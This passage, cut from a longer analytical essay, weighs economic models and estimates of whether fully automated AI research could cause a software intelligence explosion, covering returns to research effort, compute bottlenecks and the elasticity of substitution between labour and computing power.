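| Moderate scenario | 12-fold | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Conservative scenario | 5-fold | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Conservative scenario, with the weaker link between training efficiency and running costs | 3.2-fold | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| More computing power, but no gains in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 11.6 | 5.5 |

The case is less secure than a figure like ten-million-fold suggests. In the fourth row, two cautious assumptions together leave less than a year to spare, and starting from 2 million AI workers instead of 20 million would miss the threshold. In the last row, the world total grows only about 25-fold in ten years, so reaching the threshold when everyone is counted requires AI models to keep getting cheaper to run. If only researchers are counted, more computing power would be enough, provided that companies can obtain the chips.

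Giving everyone one unit is crude, because an infant then counts as much as an AI system that does an expert's job. The required growth would be lower if AI already supplied most of the total when superintelligence arrived, but never below about 58.5% a year.

### What would expert-level AI cost to run?

The estimate of 20 million assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it cost 100 times as much, the same computing power would support only 200,000 workers. Counting everyone, AI labour would then have to grow about 4.6-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold.

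Falling prices do not settle this, because they apply to abilities that AI already has. METR (2026) distinguishes the cost of reaching a fixed score from the score a system reaches when it can spend a lot. That cost is finite only if the system can reach the score at all. Matching GPT-3.5's performance on MMLU became 500 times cheaper, but GPT-3.5 was not capable enough to work as a researcher. No comparable price history can exist for expert-level research until AI systems can do it.

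Toby Ord raises this problem for AI agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointing out that time-horizon graphs show AI systems completing longer tasks but omit what the work costs. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he suggests that the cost may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks. He also argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from using much more computing power each time a model runs. If expert-level research required still more computing power per run, companies could run far fewer AI researchers than Chan and colleagues estimate.

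A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the cost of AI work with the cost of paying a human for the same task. Each leading model has a time horizon, the length of the longest tasks it completes half the time. For tasks of that length, the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen from one model to the next. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

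This is fairly good evidence that AI progress has not depended entirely on making systems too expensive to use. It supports Chan and colleagues' assumption, at least for the kinds of task in these tests. A high initial price might also matter less as the decade goes on. If running costs kept falling tenfold a year, expert-level AI that began 100 times too expensive would fall to today's costs within two years.

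The growth could still slow for other reasons. In the online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge signs that larger initial training runs bring smaller improvements than before. More of the progress has come from additional training in reasoning, but they expect those gains to slow eventually too. But they also estimate, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn. That leaves a lot of room for better algorithms, though it helps their case only if researchers can find them quickly enough.

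### Do more workers add intelligence or only labour?

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, though they accept that others may disagree. They think their 25-fold figure probably understates the growth because it leaves out gains in ability. It also leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements contributed another factor of 3 a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

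To show how much ability can matter, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. The game supports their point that more capable AI could be worth a great many extra copies. But it also counts against measuring intelligence by the number of copies, because tens of thousands of additional players did not make up for the difference in ability. Even if there were certain to be 20 million AI workers, how much they achieved would depend partly on whether many weak researchers can replace a strong one.

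### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly interested in what the extra labour would discover. They argue that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their starting point is a standard economic model:

Growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ, which represents duplicated work, to 0.75 and β, which represents how discoveries get harder to make, to 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, which is roughly its past rate, the model gives technological growth of 1.25% a year.

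Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires progress ten times as fast. Research effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as research gets harder. Over ten years, the total increase would be about 620-fold. If effort grew smoothly instead, it would have to double roughly every year, increasing about a thousandfold over the decade.

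In this model, a hundredfold increase in research labour spread evenly over ten years would not be enough, because it would produce roughly half a century of progress. The conservative scenario's ten-million-fold increase would produce more than three centuries' worth.

The obvious objection is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical labour, and that some experiments, such as drug trials in people, take a long time however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower than the simple model implies. But they argue that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not, and that AI could design better experiments, reuse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the required growth in research effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold.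 Their conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of 1,000.

That margin is less reassuring if some work has to happen in sequence. Extra researchers first take on the tasks they can do in parallel, and eventually there is little left for more of them to do. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that this is too close to a tenfold acceleration for their conclusion to be clear.

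The result falls short because the economy's growth rate reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, technological growth averages about 10.6% a year, which amounts to roughly 70 years of progress. Accounting for the increasing difficulty of discoveries would reduce that estimate further.

Trammell (2026) develops the objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory owner who doubles all the labour, land and machinery can at least make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second discovery is mostly worthless. Progress depends on how well researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that the usual models may not hold for enormous increases in research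 labour, because economists have tested them on growth of a few percent a year.

In reply, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that about half of the apparent drop in productivity from adding researchers comes from hiring less able people, a problem that identical AI systems would not have. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a LessWrong post about Trammell's work, adds that his criticism does not rule out rapid economic growth from robots that replace physical labour.

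Trammell's objection is about discoveries, so it does not directly apply to the number of AI workers. It could apply indirectly, because some of those discoveries are algorithms that make AI cheaper to run. If research on those algorithms stalled, growth in AI labour would have to come mainly from more and better chips.

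## Eth and Davidson: whether better AI speeds up AI research enough

AI models keep getting cheaper and more capable only if someone keeps finding better algorithms, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first. AI systems that do the research might make up for this, because each improvement they find enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which effect is stronger. They suppose that AI has fully automated AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. They call the result a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating, and a "fizzle" if it slows down.

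This test differs from the hundredfold threshold, because even progress that is slowing down can add up to a great deal in ten years.

### A toy model

Eth and Davidson start with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many more papers each doubling takes than the last, which is three times as many in one version of the example and 1.5 times as many in the other.

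| Doubling | Researchers at the start | Time if papers triple | Time if papers rise 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| Seventh | 64 | 23 months | 11 days |

If the number of papers triples, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress peters out. If it rises only 1.5-fold, the workforce grows faster than research gets harder, and each doubling is quicker than the one before. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinity after eight months.

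Both versions have 128 researchers after the seventh doubling. The explosion reaches that number in about seven months and the fizzle in a little over five years, so even the fizzle passes the hundredfold threshold well within ten years.

### Deriving the returns to research effort

The full model replaces papers with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, which Chan and colleagues write as:

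d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponents play the same roles as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for technology in general. Doubling *E* multiplies the pace of improvement by 2^λ, and the higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the percentage growth that a workforce of fixed size achieves.

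Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

Growth rate = *E*^λ*A*^(−β)

The difference from MacAskill and Moorhouse's model is where the labour comes from. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

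Growth rate = *cA*^(λ−β), where *c* = *k*^λ

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. As software improves, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1. If *r* equals 1, software grows exponentially.

When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the ratio *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if effort doubles every two years and software doubles every year, *r* is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from historical data, before AI automates anything. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

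The step *E* = *kA* is easiest to justify when better software only makes existing models cheaper to run. If companies also use better software to train more capable models, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### Estimates from past research

Computer chess provides unusually detailed data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by researchers at Epoch AI, uses the ratings of the chess program Stockfish to measure software quality, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. It measures research effort by the number of tests that developers run each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's main testing platform. This gives an *r* of about 0.8, so an automated version of this research would slow down. However, tests require computing power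 as well as people's ideas, so they are an imperfect measure of labour.

Eth and Davidson give more weight to the same group's estimate for computer vision, which is closer to today's leading AI systems. That central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The group's other estimates are 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

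Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeat the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They divide progress in training efficiency by growth in the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

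Ho and Whitfill try a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. They estimate continuous growth rates of 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for spending on computing power, and give computing power two-thirds of the weight. Research input then grows at about 1.15, compared with 1.1 for software efficiency, which puts *r* at about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort alone lowers the estimate of *r* for language models from well above 1 to slightly below it.

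*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate that is no more decisive. It puts the returns for efficiency alone at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Historical estimates do not describe the situation after full automation, when chips would be fixed and many of the easier discoveries already made. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times:

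| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models improve after their initial training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, which suit new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

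The result is a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

Davidson and Houlden give a reason for each adjustment but acknowledge that the sizes are largely guesswork. In the first adjustment, which matters most, they suppose that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as running four times as many copies. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a little less, and studies of human productivity, which suggest more. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be about 0.6. A separate estimate, which counts only improvements in how efficiently AI runs and ignores gains in ability, is between 1 and 2.

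Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion less formally. Based on past data, their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming AI has automated AI research and people do not intervene to slow it down.

### How fast and how large?

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the amount of progress also depends on its initial speed. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the speed-up would be less than 900-fold because the copies would duplicate work and wait for experiments. Their economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up, while survey answers from five AI researchers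 imply about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

They then run many simulations with different values for the starting speed, *r*, the penalty for working in parallel and the distance to the limits of software. They place those limits between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated systems. The forecast is for total AI progress at recent rates, which came from both chips and software:

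| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. Translating this into intelligence is harder. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase would allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That is 4,000 times as much labour, ignoring the gain in capability. If the relationship holds for smaller increases in compute, a hundredfold increase in labour would take about 3.3 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden therefore think AI labour would more likely than not increase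 nearly a hundredfold within a year.

This forecast depends mostly on the starting speed. With every input at its median, software doubles in 11 days at first and improves a hundredfold in a little over two months. (Software "doubles" in this model when the gain is as useful as running twice as many copies.) Lowering *r* to 0.4, the bottom of its range, and keeping the other inputs at their medians extends this to about eight months. Progress slows throughout those eight months, but it starts so fast that the slowdown hardly matters for reaching a hundredfold improvement within ten years.

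Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place little faith in the exact numbers. The model assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it leaves out both a radical new approach to AI and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If Erdil and Barnett are right, software alone would fall well short of a hundredfold increase.

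### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues published the most prominent version of the argument on September 28, 2026. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed. Eth and Davidson are authors too, so this version partly restates their case with wider support and does not independently confirm it.

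Eth and Davidson find a coherent path to a software-driven intelligence explosion. They say it fits the existing evidence, though they call that evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

To show how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference between them is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double about 8.5 times:

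log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The same equation shows how long a given improvement in software takes. For a hundredfold improvement, which is about 6.6 doublings, the answer is:

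4.5 × (1 − 100^(−0.39)) / (1 − 2^(−0.39)) ≈ 16 months

The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume a λ of at most 1. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17, and a hundredfold improvement in software would take about 19 months instead of 16. The forecast for the acceleration is therefore more sensitive to λ than the forecast for the hundredfold improvement.

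### What if *r* is below 1?

If *r* is below 1, this model has no lasting acceleration, but a hundredfold improvement can still happen within ten years. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, so that *r* is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. If the first still takes 4.5 months, the hundredfold improvement takes about 46 months, or just under four years.

| λ | β | *r* | Time to a hundredfold improvement | Longest first doubling that fits within ten years |
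|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 16 months | 34 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 months | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 46 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 75 months | 7 months |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 130 months | 4 months |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and β is 1, software improves at least a hundredfold unless *r* is below about 0.43. Most of the debate is about whether *r* is above or below 1, but values of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to much the same result for Pour's claim.

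The last column shows why the starting pace matters. Researchers disagree about how fast software improves today, and Tadepalli finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. In one analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. If the first doubling took 14 months and *r* were 0.8, a hundredfold improvement would take almost 12 years. But full automation should speed up research from the start, and Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out this initial jump.

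Raising the world's total intelligence a hundredfold would take more than a hundredfold increase in AI labour. If there are 20 million AI workers at the start and each counts the same as a person, AI labour has to grow about 40,000-fold. With Chan and colleagues' values, software improvements alone would achieve this in about 19 months, because the later doublings are so short. With *r* at 0.8, it would take more than 18 years.

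More chips could close that gap. At an *r* of 0.8, software would still improve about 3,000-fold in ten years, so the number of AI workers would reach the target if computing power also grew 13-fold. That is about 30% a year, far slower than its recent growth. If only researchers count, AI labour has to grow about 150-fold, and software improvements alone would be enough for that in a little over four years.

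All of these results assume that nothing else holds progress back. Long training runs could, for example, so it matters how long each round of improvement takes.

### Why the estimates could be too high

Researchers measured past software progress while computing power was growing rapidly. If the new hardware made some of the new algorithms possible, the estimates include progress that researchers could not repeat on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues on algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when companies train models with a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains when they use little. Each increase in computing power may have made new discoveries easy to find, and this would stop if hardware stayed fixed.

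Two estimates give some evidence of the size of this effect. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the computation needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use the ratio of these figures to reduce *r* from 3 to 1.7, though they note that OpenAI's method does not hold the hardware fixed either.

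Experiments need computing power too. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it accounts for about two-thirds of research input, so if the supply of chips were fixed, only the remaining third would grow as AI labour grew. In a simple model, this divides *r* by three and puts all their estimates below 1. Applying the same correction to Chan and colleagues' averages lowers *r* from 1.39 to about 0.46, and a hundredfold improvement in software then takes about 9.2 years, just within the decade. The correction assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, which is disputed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) get divergent results from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

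Another difficulty is that nearly all these estimates measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how efficiently it runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a weaker link between the two for language models, which would halve *r* from 1.4 to 0.7. But the two kinds of efficiency have sometimes improved at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16.

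The model itself may also fail at these speeds, which are far beyond the growth rates economists have tested it on. Ho and Whitfill point out that it implies an infinite number of excellent researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, when in fact they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also warns that the simple model can overstate the case for a software singularity. This objection is more serious for a forecast of ten years' progress in four months than for one of a hundredfold improvement over a decade.

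### Why they could be too low

Several other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which, in particular areas, a single improvement of this kind often had the same effect as training with at least five times as much computing power, and occasionally about 100 times as much. Because these gains multiply with those from better training algorithms, Eth and Davidson suggest that including such additional sources of progress could as much as double *r*.

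Chan and colleagues note that if many mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, improvements in ability would increase effective research labour by more than the model's proportional rule implies. Ho and Whitfill agree that this could raise *r*, but they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Measuring progress by intelligence instead of efficiency could therefore lower *r*.

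It is also uncertain whether counting papers makes the estimate of *r* too high or too low. (Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors.) A count of papers on language models leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. The measure based on OpenAI has the same problem, because the company also draws on academic research. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would reduce the estimated growth in research effort and raise *r*. But counting a whole neighbouring field would also bring in many papers that did nothing for language models.

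Automated researchers might also get around a shortage of computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Automated researchers could also find errors before an experiment starts, or stop it as soon as the result is clear. Eth and Davidson suggest that if labour became abundant while chips stayed scarce, the field might move towards methods that need fewer experiments.

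Ho and Whitfill doubt that further analysis of the same historical data can settle much of this. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The most informative versions of these experiments would require enough computing power to train a leading model, which few organisations have.

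## Whitfill and Wu: whether computing power for experiments runs short

AI research relies heavily on trial and error. A researcher with an idea for training language models better usually has to train some models to find out whether it works. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, the new researchers would have to share the machines that its human staff already use. They could choose and design experiments more carefully, but after that, their progress would be limited by how many experiments they could run. As the easier discoveries ran out, each new one would take more experiments, and progress would slow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion but concludes that it is unconvincing.

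### How well can labour replace computing power?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that a company buys the cheapest mix of computing power and labour for the research it wants to do. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the company will use about σ% more of it per researcher. (Tadepalli uses σ for something else, namely how easily one research task can replace another.)

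A standard formula combines the two inputs into research effort, *F*:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is computing power, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. Labour then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, the inputs are good substitutes, and research effort rises to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, they are strong complements, and research effort rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2.

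| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, no amount of labour can raise output above a certain ceiling. Forethought cites estimates from other parts of the economy that correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, including 0.7 for American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, the ceiling could be quite low. Giving computing power more weight would lower it further. With a σ of 0.83, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8 if computing power has a weight of two-thirds, which is the weight Ho and Whitfill give it for OpenAI.

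Whitfill and Wu show that σ also determines what a software explosion requires. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, *r*, must exceed 1, as in Eth and Davidson's simple model. If σ is 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

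### What AI companies bought as prices changed

Whitfill and Wu published the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies in August 2025. They studied DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The ranges they list would give 25.) They had to piece the data together from several sources:

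- **Labour** is each company's total number of employees, from the business database PitchBook. It does not separate researchers from other staff.
- **Wages** come from financial statements for DeepMind (2014 to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018). For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay.
- **The price of computing power** is what each company's cloud provider charged to rent AI chips, converted into a price per operation. Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used.
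- **Research computing power** is one-third of the computing power that went into the company's models that year. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported this ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied it to every company and year.

They then fitted the following equation, with a separate constant for each company:

ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing power)

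Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. The larger figure gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.9.

This version treats an hour on a given chip as equally useful for research however large the leading models are. But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments (those close in size to its largest training runs) a company could run. They calculate this number by dividing research computing power by training computing power, which adds training computing power to the regression as a control.

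The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 after allowing for errors in the data). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises too.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and prices. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data:

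| Data | σ for computing power and labour | σ for near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but the figure of 0.89 is an exception because it is below 1. Changing how they calculate prices is enough to make the inputs look like mild complements instead of substitutes.

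### Why the two estimates disagree

The same purchases can support opposite conclusions. As a simplified example, suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The quantity has risen by the square of the change in price, so σ is 2.

Now suppose that the company's largest training runs have also grown a hundredfold, and that useful experiments have to grow with them. The company can then run only as many experiments per researcher as before. Each costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company has not replaced any of them with labour, so on this view σ is 0.

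The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research computing power is always a third of training computing power, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. The assumption also explains much of the regression's high R² of 0.98, because it puts training computing power on both sides of the equation.

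*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The ratio of experiments to training would then be nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, and a wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if it stayed constant. Still, such a large gap shows that outsiders know little about the quantity that matters most.

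Neither version is clearly better. The first uses more reliable data, but if it described research correctly, adding training computing power should not have changed the estimate of σ, which in fact changed greatly. Companies' purchases may also reflect factors other than substitution, such as general productivity gains. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages to predict each company's wages, and got similar results (2.77 and 0.13). But four companies are too few to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed.

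### Ways around a shortage of experiments

If small experiments could show what works in large models, companies would not need to run near-frontier experiments. OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 show that such extrapolation sometimes works, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve it. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many. This fixed gain does not change the conditions for endless acceleration, because the experiments still have to grow with the largest models. But if automated researchers achieved a thousandfold gain that human researchers had not, it could contribute greatly to a hundredfold increase in intelligence.

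Forethought argues that more efficient software undermines the objection, because a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability with the same computing power. A sceptic can reply that the largest training runs benefit by the same proportion, so a company that uses the gain to build more capable models can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. A company could avoid this by holding the ability of its largest models constant for a while and using the freed computing power for research.

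Forethought adds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen significantly over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of computing power for AI. If these experiments were a strict bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, at least if experiments were already the scarcer input, but it does not show that a vastly larger workforce could make progress without them.

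Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental "taste" of AI systems with that of human experts, finds that the systems' taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. An earlier forecasting model assumed about 8 points. With the new figure, the share of its simulations in which better taste alone causes accelerating progress rises from 51% to 88%. The calculation rests on assumptions about the parts of research taste that *TasteVal* does not measure, but it identifies a gain that a count of researchers leaves out.

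The same problem affects economists' estimates of σ, which measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Economic data also cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could change it by several factors of ten. Longer-run estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise around whichever input is abundant.

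Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model or better training data, need few or no large experiments. Forethought argues that AI progress can continue as long as one such way to improve AI remains available. This is a reasonable argument for some further progress, but the methods that need the least computing power may not improve AI as much as those that need more.

Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. Within this range, computing power matters little at first. With 100 times the labour, research would be 6 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be about 20 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 316 times as fast if σ is 1. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

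### Methods that work only at large scale

Extrapolating from small experiments fails when a method's advantage appears only in large models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for the initial stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Someone who tested these algorithms only on small models would have missed much of the improvement.

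Cunningham and colleagues use two simple equations to show what this could mean. Researchers usually assume that capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training computing power, *T*. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them:

Capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 10 and *A* rises from 10 to 1,000. Under the usual assumption, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Under the alternative, it stays at 100 until the company obtains more computing power. In that case, automated researchers might discover excellent algorithms that nobody could fully use yet.

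However, companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year. If the supply of chips had been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale, so the historical pattern does not show that such methods are rare.

### How many researchers can work at once?

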